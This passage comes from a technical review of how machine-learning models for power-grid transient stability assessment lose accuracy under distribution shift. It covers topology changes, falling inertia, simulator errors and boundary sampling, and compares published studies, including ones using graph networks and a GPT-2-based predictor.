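Covariate shift is measured by pairing old cases with new ones so that the total distance between their inputs is as small as possible, apart from a small smoothing term. Concept shift is the average difference between the outcomes of the paired cases. The factor a is larger when the model's output changes more steeply with its input, and b depends on how the error is measured.

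In the inertia example, the loads are the same before and after, so there is no covariate shift. The old error is also zero, which leaves only the concept shift. The outcome changes for 45% of the cases, which equals the model's new error rate. But calculating that 45% required labels for the new cases, and an operator who already had them for a representative set could test the model directly.

The factor *a* can also make the bound too loose to be useful, even after a modest covariate shift. A good stability classifier switches abruptly from "stable" to "unstable" at the boundary, so this factor is large.

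The inertia example shows that an algorithm cannot identify the new boundary from unlabelled measurements alone. These measurements are identical at both values of H, so any algorithm that receives only them must give the same answers for both grids. At every load between 0.85 and 1.12, the shared answer is wrong for one of the grids.

Arowolo and colleagues cite a more general result here. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that have labelled data from the old conditions but only unlabelled data from the new ones. They considered three assumptions:

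- The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
- Some single classifier of the chosen type has a low error on both.
- The rule linking input to label has not changed.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a proof that the third assumption does not guarantee success unless the other two also hold. If either is missing, there are tasks in which the learner's error exceeds one half with probability greater than one half. These failures can occur even under covariate shift, where the rule is unchanged. The inertia example is a harder case because the rule has changed, so no classifier based on load alone can suit both grids.

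Ben-David and colleagues also examined the popular fix of giving more weight to old training cases that resemble the new inputs. They built pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly helps the model on one task and severely harms it on the other.

These worst-case results prove that bad cases exist, but they do not estimate how often a real grid produces one. They also apply to learners that rely on data alone, whereas power engineers have the equations. Anyone who knows the new value of H can calculate the limit of 0.85 from the swing equation without new labels. The argument rules out a guarantee only for a model that receives neither new labels nor information about what has changed.

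### When the scenario becomes an input

Adding Φ to the inputs turns concept shift into covariate shift. A load of 1.0 with an H of 5 seconds and the same load with an H of 2.5 seconds are then two different points, and a model can learn a different label for each. If the training data contain scenarios on both sides of the new one, the model can interpolate, as Arowolo and colleagues point out. Otherwise, it still has to extrapolate.

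The generator example shows the difference. Suppose that a very simple model learns the load limits at 2.5 and 5 seconds and draws a straight line through them:

| H (seconds) | True load limit | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 (training) |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 5.0 | 1.12 | 1.12 (training) |

Between the two training values, the estimate is slightly too low, which causes a few false alarms. Below both values, it is too high, so the model misses every instability between 0.66 and 0.74. A neural network would fit a different curve, but it would have no more data at 1.5 seconds than this model does. Adding a column for H would not help if all the data came from one value of H.

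Unlike inertia, which is a single number, a fault location or a topology has no natural place on a scale. Arowolo and colleagues use the electrical distances (based on impedance) from the faulted bus to eight reference buses as a fault's coordinates. Faults at electrically close buses get similar coordinates, but two faults at the same bus get identical coordinates even if protection clears them by disconnecting different lines.

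Their data show how much it can matter which line is disconnected to clear a fault. On a 68-bus grid, they simulated a short circuit at bus 54 that protection cleared after 0.1 seconds by disconnecting one line. The grid stayed stable in 90% of operating conditions when this was the line to bus 55, 52% when it was the line to bus 53, and 50% when it was the line to bus 25. Assuming the same mix of conditions, a perfect model of the first case would therefore miss an instability in at least 40% of all conditions if it were used for the last case.

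To separate such cases, the researchers added eight numbers that measure how much the disconnection changes the electrical distances. This removes one hidden part of Φ but leaves others. For example, they used the same clearing time for every contingency, so a slower breaker would still cause concept shift. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) goes further by giving its stability model the faulted line, the fault's position along it, and the times at which the fault starts and ends.

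A pre-fault model always needs someone to specify the fault. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* explains that lightning, vegetation and equipment failure cause faults, and that the measured power flows contain no information about where a fault will occur.

Post-fault measurements carry more information about the scenario. During the fault, the example generator's rotor accelerates at ωPm/(2H). After 0.1 seconds at a load of 1.0, it has moved ahead by 9° if H is 5 seconds and by 18° if H is 2.5. A post-fault model could use this difference to distinguish the two grids. But if all its training data came from the higher-inertia grid, an advance of 18° at that load would lie outside that data, so the model would still have to extrapolate.

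Adding inputs also makes the possible conditions harder to cover, because the number of training samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs (Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer, 2025, *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*). With ten values for each input, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. Many combinations never occur because a grid's inputs are strongly related, but the rest can still far outnumber those engineers can simulate. According to the same study, no established theory limits a neural network's error outside its training data.

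### Why grids are prone to shift

A grid with 500 lines has 501 possible topologies with at most one line out of service and 125,251 with at most two. Operators of real grids encounter many of them. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* examined 4,393 hourly states from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator, over 214 days. They contained 1,785 different combinations of line status, of which 1,049 occurred only once. For half of the combinations that recurred, the first and last occurrences were within three hours of each other.

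Two layouts count as different even if only one unimportant line differs, so the count overstates how often the security boundary moves. But it does show that engineers cannot expect to collect much data for each exact layout before the grid's layout changes.

Wind and solar power change the grid more slowly but more deeply. *Artificial intelligence techniques for dynamic security assessments* (Cuevas, Álvarez-Malebrán and colleagues, 2024) reports that worldwide wind capacity grew from 270 to 825 gigawatts between 2012 and 2021, and solar capacity from 102 to 843. These plants connect through converters, electronic devices whose software determines how they react to a disturbance. Their output varies with the weather, which widens the range of operating conditions. They also displace rotating machines, which reduces inertia. Cuevas and colleagues warn that, as a result, the most critical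 operating conditions may no longer be the ones engineers used to study.

The boundary between secure and insecure conditions can move far. Bellizio and colleagues replaced 40% of the thermal generation on a 14-bus grid with wind farms. For one fault, the share of secure operating conditions fell from 70% to 20%. If the mix of operating conditions was the same before and after, at least half of them changed label. For two other faults, the share fell from 70% to 60% and 50%. Inertia was not the only cause, since they also used a different model for most of the lines and cut two of the converters' control settings by 99%.

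Stability was easier to predict on the modified, low-inertia grid than on the original. For the first fault, a decision tree trained and tested on the original grid was 75.3% accurate, while always answering "secure" would have been about 70% accurate. A tree trained and tested on the modified grid was 97.8% accurate, compared with about 80% for always answering "insecure". Low inertia therefore does not necessarily make stability harder to predict. The danger is that operators keep using a model trained on the old boundary between secure and insecure conditions.

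Lower inertia can also improve stability, unlike in the single-generator example. *Transient Stability Analysis for Grid Following Converters in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2025) studied a converter that has to stay synchronised with a rotating machine. More inertia in the machine helped in some situations but shortened the critical clearing time in others. Engineers therefore cannot correct an old model just by lowering its limits whenever inertia falls.

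Changes to control settings are another source of concept shift. They are easy to overlook because a manufacturer can update a converter's software without visibly changing the steady state. *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* lists controller updates among the reasons the parameters of a grid's dynamic model are often uncertain or change over time.

Electricity markets also change where power is generated. Power stations with low bids normally run first, so a change in fuel prices or wind can shift production from one region to another while total demand stays the same. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* names generator dispatch as one of the main sources of differences between training and operation. The change is covariate shift if the same machines stay connected and only their outputs change. If some of them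 shut down, the inertia and the available voltage control change too, which can cause concept shift.

Finally, it is cheaper to operate near the stability limit, where a small shift matters most, and fast assessment is used partly because it could allow smaller safety margins. The example generator survives the 0.2-second fault at a load of 0.6 with either value of H. But suppose an operator runs it at 1.10 because a model predicts a limit of 1.12. If H falls by 10%, to 4.5 seconds, the true limit drops to 1.08 and the generator would no longer survive the fault.

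Average error rates may also be misleading, because a shift that changes the outcome in a small fraction of randomly sampled conditions could change it in a large fraction of the conditions operators choose.

### Errors in the simulator

A model can be wrong from its first day of use if the simulator that labels its training data follows a different rule from the real grid. The effect is the same as a concept shift between training and operation, even though nothing on the grid has changed.

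Suppose the simulator's database gives H as 5 seconds, but the real machine has 4.5. The simulator then labels loads between 1.08 and 1.12 as stable for the 0.2-second fault, although the real machine is unstable at those loads. A model trained on these labels can still score 100% on held-out test data, because the test labels contain the same error. Adding more simulations with the same H would only make the model match the simulator's incorrect stability boundary more closely.

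Simulated labels can be wrong because the simulation uses wrong parameters or simplified equations. Arowolo and colleagues treat their simulated labels as the ground truth and, following the published description of their test grid, model all loads as constant impedances. Such a load draws power in proportion to the square of the voltage, so at 70% of normal voltage it draws 49% of its normal power. Real motors behave differently, which can change how fast nearby generators accelerate during a fault.

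Converters make the choice of equations more important. Cuevas and colleagues explain that traditional stability studies focus on the relatively slow movements of rotating machines and leave out faster electrical effects. As converters replace these machines, the faster effects begin to dominate, and ignoring them can lead to wrong conclusions. Even studies designed for low-inertia grids have to simplify. For example, the converter model that Bellizio and colleagues used cannot distinguish between types of generation behind the converter or account for the weather.

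Sending doubtful cases back to the simulator does not correct errors that came from the simulator itself. Engineers can find such errors by comparing simulations with measurements from real disturbances. But few of these records contain an instability, so evidence about the simulator's accuracy is scarcest near the security boundary.

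## How much accuracy is lost, and which changes do most harm?

Disconnecting one line often leaves a trained model about as accurate as before, but in the worst cases the model is wrong more than half the time. In *Machine-learned security assessment for changing system topologies*, Bellizio, Cremer and Strbac (2022) measured the effect of 42 line outages on the 68-bus test grid.

The researchers generated 20,000 operating conditions for the complete grid and 10,000 for each version with a line missing, with loads up to 50% above or below nominal. They simulated nine faults, each lasting 0.1 seconds, and trained one decision tree per fault on the complete grid. The inputs were the voltage magnitudes at the 68 buses, without the voltage angles, which carry more information about the topology.

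Even on the complete grid, the trees averaged only 89% accuracy. Support vector machines, neural networks and two kinds of tree ensemble scored between 89% and 92%. The researchers attribute these modest scores to the extreme range of loads.

The study reports detailed results for a fault on the line between buses 31 and 38. The tree's accuracy fell below 92% on 14 of the 42 changed topologies and was at least 92% on the other 28. It averaged 76.62% on the 17 topologies that a warning measure flagged as harmful. Three of those were false warnings, with accuracy above 92%, so the tree must have averaged only about 72% or 73% on the 14 harmful ones. On one topology, retraining improved accuracy by 52%. If this means percentage points, as it does in the study's averages, the old tree was right in fewer than half of the cases.

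An average over all 42 topologies would hide this, because it would be at least 85%, not far below the 89% that the nine trees averaged on the complete grid.

### Flagging harmful outages without simulation

Operators cannot measure the old tree's accuracy on a new topology without simulating new cases. Bellizio and her co-authors therefore looked for a warning sign in the steady-state data, which a power flow calculation provides quickly. Their measure takes four steps:

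1. An algorithm selects a small set of voltages that together contain nearly all the available information about stability. Statisticians call such a set a Markov blanket. A tree trained on these voltages alone was as accurate as one trained on all 68.
2. The tree sorts operating conditions into its final groups, first those from the old topology and then those from the new one.
3. In each group, the computer draws one convex hull around the old conditions and another around the new ones. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points, like a rubber band stretched around pins.
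4. The computer measures how far apart the two hulls are and averages the result over all groups.

The distance in the last step is the Hausdorff distance. For hulls X and Y with corners x and y, it is

d(X, Y) = max{ max over x of (min over y of |x − y|), max over y of (min over x of |x − y|) }

The distance between the two hulls is the largest distance from any corner of either hull to the nearest corner of the other. Suppose there is only one input, on an arbitrary scale, and in one group it ranged from 2.0 to 4.0 before the outage and from 1.0 to 3.8 afterwards. The upper ends are 0.2 apart and the lower ends are 1.0 apart, so the distance is 1.0.

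Two operating conditions can have similar voltages and still lie on opposite sides of the security boundary. A simple distance between the old and new data would not reflect this difference, so it is important to compare conditions group by group.

For the fault between buses 31 and 38, the researchers set the warning threshold at 0.85, which corresponded to an accuracy of about 92%. The measure flagged all 14 harmful outages and three harmless ones. In those three cases the voltages had shifted, but the old tree was slightly more accurate than on the complete grid. A needless warning uses some computing time, which is much less harmful than relying on a bad model.

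The researchers calibrated the threshold on the same 42 topologies they used in the test, so this result shows only that the measure works for new operating conditions under known outages. It does not show how well the threshold would work for an outage that nobody had simulated. For calibration, they used 7,000 labelled conditions per topology, or 294,000 simulations for a single fault. The measure hardly changed when they used 85% less data, so fewer simulations might have been enough.

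The threshold also performed poorly when the researchers applied it, without recalibration, to eight other faults. For five of these, most of the selected voltages lay in the same electrical region as the original fault, and the measure missed 20% of the harmful outages. For the other three, it missed almost half.

The measure also misses changes that affect stability but not the inputs, because it depends only on the inputs. In the earlier example, halving a generator's inertia leaves the steady-state measurements the same. The hulls would coincide and the distance would be zero, even though the correct answer changes in 45% of cases.

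### Retraining with fewer simulations

The researchers used the same hulls to choose data for retraining. They kept an old condition if it lay inside the region of the new ones, and simulated a new condition only if it lay outside the region of the old ones. On average, they kept 4,307 of the 20,000 old conditions and simulated 684 of 1,500 new ones. The table compares this method's average accuracy after harmful outages with that of the alternatives.

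| Training data | Old conditions | New simulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 20,000 | 0 | 76.62% |
| All old and all new | 20,000 | 1,500 | 83.26% |
| New only | 0 | 1,500 | 83.85% |
| Selected old, all new | 4,307 | 1,500 | 85.54% |
| Selected old, selected new | 4,307 | 684 | 85.39% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any new simulations, since halving their number lowered accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Adding selected old data helped slightly, but adding all of it did slight harm, possibly because the outage made some of the old labels wrong. The selection compares only the inputs, so it does not remove every case with a wrong label. Even the best retrained trees were wrong in about one case in seven.

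Each simulation of the 68-bus grid takes 0.2 seconds, so running 684 instead of 1,500 saves less than three minutes. The saving would matter more on a large grid. For the French transmission system, with 1,886 buses and 1,000 possible topology changes, the researchers estimated that the simulations would take 71 hours with their method and 472 hours without it.

They estimated these savings for the French grid rather than measuring them, assuming that the percentage reductions from the 68-bus grid would also apply and that each simulation would still take 0.2 seconds. At the commonly cited 56 seconds per simulation for the French system, the same numbers of simulations would take about 20,000 and 132,000 hours of processor time. The relative saving is the same, but even the smaller number of simulations would no longer finish within a few days on one processor.

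### Line outages compared with changes in power

In their 2025 extrapolation study, Arowolo and colleagues compared continuous changes, such as a rise in load, with discrete ones, such as the loss of a line, on a nine-bus grid with three generators. They used DeepONet, the neural operator described earlier, to predict two seconds of motion from the state just after a disturbance.

Each experiment used 10,000 simulated trajectories to train the surrogate. For the continuous disturbance, the training data included changes of up to 50% in either direction in each generator's power, and the test data included reductions of 50% to 70%. For the discrete disturbance, the training data included outages of four lines, and the test data included outages of two others. The table shows the largest error in the rotor angle.

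| Disturbance | Within the training range | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power change, same starting state | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.3 times |
| Power change, varying starting state | 0.03 | 0.15 | 5 times |
| Line outage, varying starting state | 0.01 | 4.14 | about 400 times |

The surrogate for line outages had the smallest error on familiar outages and by far the largest on unfamiliar ones, so its excellent test score did not indicate that it would fail. The paper does not make the unit of these errors clear. If it is radians, an error of 4.14 is about 237 degrees, more than the 180-degree separation that many studies count as a loss of synchronism.

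The comparison supports the view that unfamiliar outages are harder to predict, but the two tests were not equally demanding. The power changes went only slightly beyond the training range, while the new outages produced networks absent from the surrogate's training data, which covered only four outages. Every trajectory in the study was stable, so the study could not measure how many instabilities the surrogate would have missed.

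After the researchers added 100 trajectories from the new conditions and briefly continued training, the model's error fell by a factor of about 100 for line outages but rose slightly for power changes. Generating the trajectories and updating the model took 46 seconds, but the researchers doubt that this approach would help on a large grid, where operators cannot know which of the many possible topologies to sample.

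A surrogate that works only for familiar topologies also has less time to repay its cost. Generating the data and training the model took 4,365 seconds, and each prediction saves about 0.2 seconds compared with simulation. It therefore breaks even after roughly 22,000 predictions. (The paper's figure of 6.9 million comes from dividing by the surrogate's own running time instead of the time it saves.)

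An unfamiliar fault location is another discrete change. In their 2026 study of 22 contingencies on the 68-bus grid, Arowolo and colleagues first withheld one contingency from the training data but kept any others at the same bus. Their model, which used electrical distances to describe the fault, performed fairly well. When they withheld every contingency at a bus, its performance dropped sharply and was only slightly better than that of models without the distances.

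Several changes can also happen at once. Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with eight neural networks that calculate power flows. These networks do not judge stability, but they face the same changes in topology and load. They were trained on one layout of a 14-bus grid and tested on 50 others that differed from it by increasing amounts. Errors tended to grow with the difference from the original layout.

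Liu and her co-authors also checked how many of the predicted states came close to satisfying the laws of electric circuits. For three of the networks, 56% to 80% did when only the topology changed, and 5% to 42% did when the pattern of loads changed as well. They conclude that the combination is harder than a change of topology alone. But the combined test used only the 20 most distant layouts, while the other test used all 50, so part of the drop may come from the greater distance.

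### Evidence from a model of western North America

Test grids with 9 or 68 buses are much smaller than real ones. In *ML-Based Power System Stability Assessment Considering Network Topology Changes*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2023) used a model of the western North American grid with more than 20,000 buses. They simulated many topology changes and trained a random forest and a neural network on the combined data to predict the critical clearing time and the lowest frequency the grid would reach after a disturbance. The researchers judged both models accurate enough for online use.

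This is encouraging evidence that learned models can work at the scale of a real grid and that one model can serve several topologies. But when a model is trained on combined data from every topology, its accuracy mainly reflects how well it interpolates. Bellizio and her co-authors instead trained on one topology and measured the loss of accuracy on others. Engineers need to withhold whole topologies from training to learn how well a model handles a new one.

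The range of operating conditions can also be narrow on a large model, because realistic cases are hard to prepare. Dong, Mandich and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Based Faster-Than-Real-Time Stability Assessment of Large Power Systems*, started from 228 records of how the western grid was running on 28 March 2019. After converting and tuning them and excluding cases that would not solve, they had 69 left for transient stability, which they divided among training, validation and testing.

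One version of the inputs included the output of 4,270 generators and the inertia of 3,336 synchronous machines. That is more than 7,600 inputs for 69 cases, or about 110 times as many inputs as cases. A single spring day also contains little of the variation that a model would face over a year, such as summer demand peaks or long maintenance outages. The model makes a prediction in less than 0.2 milliseconds whether or not the conditions are familiar.

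### Why low-inertia grids can be easier to learn

Bellizio and colleagues report that machine learning was up to 40% more accurate on low-inertia grids than on high-inertia ones, which seems at first to contradict the evidence that changes on the grid harm learned models.

The 40% figure is the approximate rise in F1 score, from 59.2% to 98.5%, for one fault on the 14-bus grid. Accuracy rose by 22.5 percentage points. Much of the F1 increase came from the larger share of insecure conditions, which grew from 30% to 80%. That change alone would raise the F1 score of a model that labels every condition insecure from about 46% to 89%.

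The results for the other two faults on this grid are clearer evidence of an improvement. For a fault on the line between buses 3 and 4, a decision tree was 70.2% accurate on the original grid, where always answering "secure" would have scored about 70%. On the low-inertia grid, a new tree reached 93%, compared with about 60% for always giving the more common answer. For the fault between buses 2 and 5, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 92%.

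The researchers attribute this to the shape of the security boundary. When they plotted conditions by generator output, a straight line could separate most secure conditions from insecure ones on the low-inertia grid, while the boundary on the original grid was much more irregular. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since their faults lasted 0.6 seconds, about six times the typical clearing time, and accuracy on the 68-bus grid fell slightly.

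The researchers trained a new model for each grid and tested it on the same grid, so they measured how hard each grid's boundary is to learn. These results are consistent with failure under shift, because a boundary can become simpler and still move so far that the old model is useless.

Their data imply an upper limit on an old model's accuracy. If the share of secure conditions falls from 70% to 20% and the mix of conditions stays the same, at least half of the conditions change label. A model that reproduced the old boundary perfectly would therefore classify at most half of them correctly.

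| Faulted line, 14-bus grid | Secure before | Secure after | Accuracy of new tree | Highest possible accuracy of a perfect old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 70% | 20% | 97.8% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 70% | 60% | 93% | 90% |
| 2–5 | 70% | 50% | 92% | 80% |

The limit is lower if some conditions also changed from insecure to secure. The same change to the grid can thus greatly reduce accuracy for one fault and possibly only slightly for another. Similarly, one line outage severely reduced the accuracy of a decision tree that most other outages hardly affected.

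### Comparing the tests

These studies differ in grid size, in the changes they tested and in what they measured, so their results cannot be combined to rank the changes by how much harm they do.

| Study | Grid | Change between training and test | Main measure | Missed instabilities reported separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellizio and colleagues, topology | 68 buses | 42 single-line outages | Accuracy | No |
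| Arowolo and colleagues, extrapolation | 9 buses | Larger power changes, new line outages | Trajectory error | No, stable cases only |
| Jia and colleagues | Over 20,000 buses | Several topologies, combined data | Predicted clearing time and lowest frequency | Not applicable to a predicted time |
| Bellizio and colleagues, low inertia | 14 and 68 buses | None, new model for each grid | Accuracy and F1 score | No, only as part of the F1 score |
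| Arowolo and colleagues, contingencies | 68 buses | New faults and fault locations | Several, including balanced accuracy | Yes, as the share of unstable cases caught |

The topology study gives the clearest measurement of lost accuracy, but it does not show how dangerous the errors were. Between 30% and 70% of the conditions belonged to one class, depending on the data set. If 30% were unstable, a tree with 76.62% accuracy could have missed more than three quarters of the unstable cases, or it could have missed none and made only false alarms.

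Both kinds of failure occur in practice. The model in *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* was only 67.8% accurate on a 39-bus grid for which it had no stability labels. Almost all its errors were false alarms, and it detected practically every unstable case.

In a 2026 study by Arowolo and colleagues, an older method designed to judge many contingencies at once missed most unstable cases for one contingency, even without a shift in operating conditions. Only 1% of that contingency's cases were unstable, and the method caught 3.1% of them.

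Models that predict a clearing time need a similar distinction, because the average error combines overestimates, which can hide an instability, with underestimates, which cause at most a false alarm.

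## Can a model be trained to handle conditions it has not seen?

Better training can prepare a model for new operating conditions and, to some extent, for new network layouts. Models do much worse on grids for which they had no stability labels in training. On such grids, one recent model raised an alarm for nearly every fault, and another missed about three in ten unstable cases. Researchers have tried to improve results by choosing training cases more carefully, giving the model a description of the network, and building in physics.

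### Sampling near the security boundary

A classifier learns little from a case far from the security boundary, because almost any plausible boundary would put that case on the correct side. Random sampling produces mostly such cases. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, drew 4,000 random operating conditions on each of two test grids. Only 110 were close to the boundary on the 39-bus grid, and 138 on the 162-bus grid.

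Their toolbox searches for boundary cases in four steps:

1. An optimisation algorithm rules out large regions where no operating condition can respect the limits on voltages, line flows and generator outputs.
2. The software draws 4,000 starting points from the remaining region and adjusts those that still break a limit.
3. From each starting point, it calculates how a small change in each generator's output would affect stability. It then moves towards the boundary in steps that shrink as it gets closer.
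4. Once it is close, it stores the condition and examines the neighbouring ones.

The researchers counted a condition as secure if it was within all the limits and small oscillations died out fast enough. They did not simulate short circuits, so their results are only indirect evidence about transient stability. A similar search for transient stability would need a margin such as the critical clearing time, and computing each value takes many simulations.

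The researchers trained decision trees on 10,000 conditions from each of three sources. The first was uniform sampling. The second was importance sampling, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the boundary cases found so far and draws new cases from a narrower version of it. The third was the toolbox, which placed 79% to 85% of its conditions near the boundary. The table shows the trees' F1 scores on the 162-bus grid.

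| Training data | Uniform test cases | Importance-sampled test cases | Toolbox test cases | Cases closest to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Toolbox | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The tree trained on uniform data scored 0.98 on similar test cases and 0.42 close to the boundary, so its test score said little about the cases that matter most. The toolbox data improved the boundary score without any loss on uniform cases. (The boundary cases came from the toolbox as well, which probably favoured the tree trained on its data.)

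Concentrating on the boundary still has drawbacks. The toolbox tree scored 0.82 on the importance-sampled cases, compared with 0.97 for the tree trained on such cases. On the 39-bus grid, secure and insecure conditions overlapped so much that the boundary was hard to locate, and importance sampling gave slightly worse boundary scores than uniform sampling. Giraud and colleagues suggest that targeted sampling can favour some parts of a widely spread boundary, and conclude that a good data set also needs cases further from the boundary.

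In a separate test on the 162-bus grid, using equal numbers of secure and insecure cases raised the boundary score from 0.59 to 0.85.

If half the training cases are insecure but only 5% of real operating conditions are, the model learns odds of insecurity that are about 19 times too high. Bayes' rule can correct this when the cases within each class have the same characteristics in training as in operation, but boundary sampling deliberately changes those characteristics. Engineers would therefore have to recalibrate the probabilities on representative conditions. Historical records can supply these, except for situations that have never occurred on the grid.

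Boundary sampling also ties the data to one boundary. In the single-generator example, the load limit for a 0.2-second fault is 1.12 when the inertia constant H is 5 seconds. Suppose engineers sample only loads between 1.00 and 1.25. If H halves, the limit falls to 0.85 and every sampled load becomes unstable. Simulating the same loads again would not show where the new boundary is.

### Sampling the area around a fault

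Engineers can also use their knowledge of how disturbances spread to choose training data. The generators closest to a fault usually determine whether the grid stays stable, so the data should focus more on the loads that most affect those generators. Meghdadi, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Versatile and Robust Transient Stability Assessment via Instance Transfer Learning*, tested this on four line faults in the 39-bus grid.

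The standard training set had 15,000 cases in which every load varied between 60% and 140% of its initial value. The alternative set kept 10,000 cases of this kind and added 5,000 in which only selected loads varied, between 40% and 160%. For the fault on the line between buses 21 and 22, the researchers selected eight loads that strongly influenced the nearby generators and lines.

The added cases have a different distribution from the ones the model will face, so the researchers used a boosting algorithm, which combines many simple models and reweights the training cases during training. The algorithm reduces the weight of added cases that the model keeps getting wrong. The researchers also chose the penalties for each type of error to minimise missed instabilities while keeping accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the best available.

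| Faulted line | Unstable cases missed, standard data | Unstable cases missed, with fault-area data | Stable cases with false alarms, standard data | Stable cases with false alarms, with fault-area data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–22 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 14–15 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| 17–18 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 3–4 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 13.4% | 11.9% |

The method missed fewer instabilities for all four faults, and false alarms rose for only one. The total number of training cases was the same, so local sampling made better use of the simulations. But the test cases had the same distribution as the standard training data, so the study leaves open whether local sampling helps when conditions shift.

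### Training on many topologies

Including several network topologies in the training data lets a model interpolate between them, as in the study of the western North American grid. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, trained several kinds of model on 21 topologies of the 68-bus grid, then tested them on those 21 and on one left out of training.

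One study compared models by F2 score, which is similar to the F1 score but penalises missed alarms more heavily. The average score over all 22 grid topologies was about 0.95 for the study's own neural network, 0.85 for a support vector machine and 0.74 for a decision tree. Most of the models scored far lower on the one topology missing from the training data than on the others. The drop was largest for decision trees, random forests and support vector machines.

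The researchers deliberately picked two topologies that differed greatly from the normal layout and included one of them in the training data. Only the other became an outlier, so an unusual layout is not necessarily hard to judge if the model has seen examples of it. Because the study held out only one topology, and an extreme one, it cannot show how a typical new outage would affect these models.

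Training on every layout is impossible on a large grid, which is one reason to give the model the network itself.

### Graph networks on unfamiliar grids

A graph network applies the same learned formula at every bus, so engineers can run it on a grid with a different number of buses from the one it was trained on. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of such methods for power systems, describes three uses in transient stability assessment: classifying the whole grid as stable or unstable, estimating a stability margin, and identifying critical generators and vulnerable areas.

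In *Predicting the Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids Using Machine Learning*, Nauck, Büttner and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network on synthetic grids and then tried it on a standard test grid. They generated 1,000 synthetic grids, each with 70 to 80 buses and supplied entirely by renewable sources through converters. For each bus, they simulated 1,000 random states that a fault there might leave behind. The graph network learned to predict the share of these states from which voltages and frequencies throughout the grid stayed within prescribed limits.

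The graph network explained 96.7% of the variation between buses (R²) on synthetic grids held back from training and 89.7% on the standard 72-bus grid, so the unexplained share roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 10.3%. A tree-based model that used only local data for each bus explained 63% and 72%, respectively, so the network layout was clearly useful on both.

The standard grid had a new layout and new loads, but the researchers had given it the same converter models and line parameters as the synthetic grids, and it was no larger than they were. The researchers also warn that 72 buses on one grid are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

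Larger tests require a lot of computation. *Toward Dynamic Stability Assessment of Power Grid Topologies using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applied graph networks to a synthetic 1,910-node grid based on the layout of the Texan network. The simulations that produced the correct answers took 127,000 hours of processor time, even though the researchers cut the number of disturbances from 10,000 to 1,000. They also simplified the grid to little more than its connections, and they drew no conclusions about the real Texan grid. According to a related paper, *Towards dynamic stability analysis of sustainable power grids using graph neural networks* (2022), the same calculation on a fully detailed model appeared infeasible.

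Because simulating large grids takes a lot of computation, a model that transfers from small grids to large ones is attractive, but testing whether it works on large grids is hard for the same reason.

### One representation for many grids

*A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (September 2026) separates describing a grid from judging its stability. A first network, the encoder, turns each bus and line into a list of 192 numbers. It learned without stability labels, by filling in data the researchers had hidden in 6,866 operating cases from 67 families of grids. Its inputs include each generator's inertia constant, which many other models leave out.

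The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict stability from the encoder's output and a description of the fault. The labels came from 23,250 simulated faults on a 118-bus grid and a 36-bus grid. They tested the model on new operating conditions on these two grids and on 10,500 faults on the 39-bus grid.

| Test grid | Stability labels from this grid in training? | Accuracy | Unstable events caught |
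|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | Yes | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| 36 buses | Yes | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| 39 buses | No | 67.8% | 100.0% |

The figures are medians of five training runs for the first two grids and means for the third.

The model caught every unstable event on the 39-bus grid, but the study attributes this to a tendency to predict instability almost everywhere, which produced about 3,400 false alarms. If 61% of the events on this grid were unstable, as on the other two grids, the model correctly classified only about one in six stable events.

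Such a model would save operators almost no work, because simulating every case that raised an alarm would mean simulating nearly all cases. Its accuracy would also be far below 67.8% on a real grid, where most cases are stable.

The encoder had already processed operating conditions from the 39-bus grid during pretraining, but without stability labels. Pretraining on this unlabeled data was evidently not enough for the model to locate the grid's security boundary.

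The results for the two familiar grids also need careful interpretation, because the study counted voltage and frequency problems as instability. Only 57% of the unstable events on those grids involved generators losing synchronism. The model correctly identified loss of synchronism in 88% of these events, and voltage instability in 99% of the events that had it.

### A language model that predicts rotor angles

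*Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (December 2025) uses a model that handles one generator at a time and leaves out the grid's network. It reads 1.3 seconds of a generator's measurements and predicts how they continue, so it can run on a grid with any number of generators. The core is GPT-2, a language model pretrained on text. The researchers froze its main layers and trained less than 1% of its parameters on simulated trajectories from the 39-bus grid.

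They use "universal" in three senses, which are very different tests:

- **Operating conditions.** The model has to predict both stable and unstable trajectories under varying loads. Its mean squared error was 0.137, compared with 0.360 for the best competitor. But loads ranged from 70% to 130% of nominal in training and testing alike, so this was not a test of new conditions.
- **Faults.** After training on single faults, the model had to predict the effects of two or three simultaneous ones on the same grid. Its error rose only slightly, to 0.163 and 0.154. The best competitor's error rose to 0.563 and 0.981.
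- **Grids.** The model had to work on other grids, first without any data from them and then after further training on a small amount.

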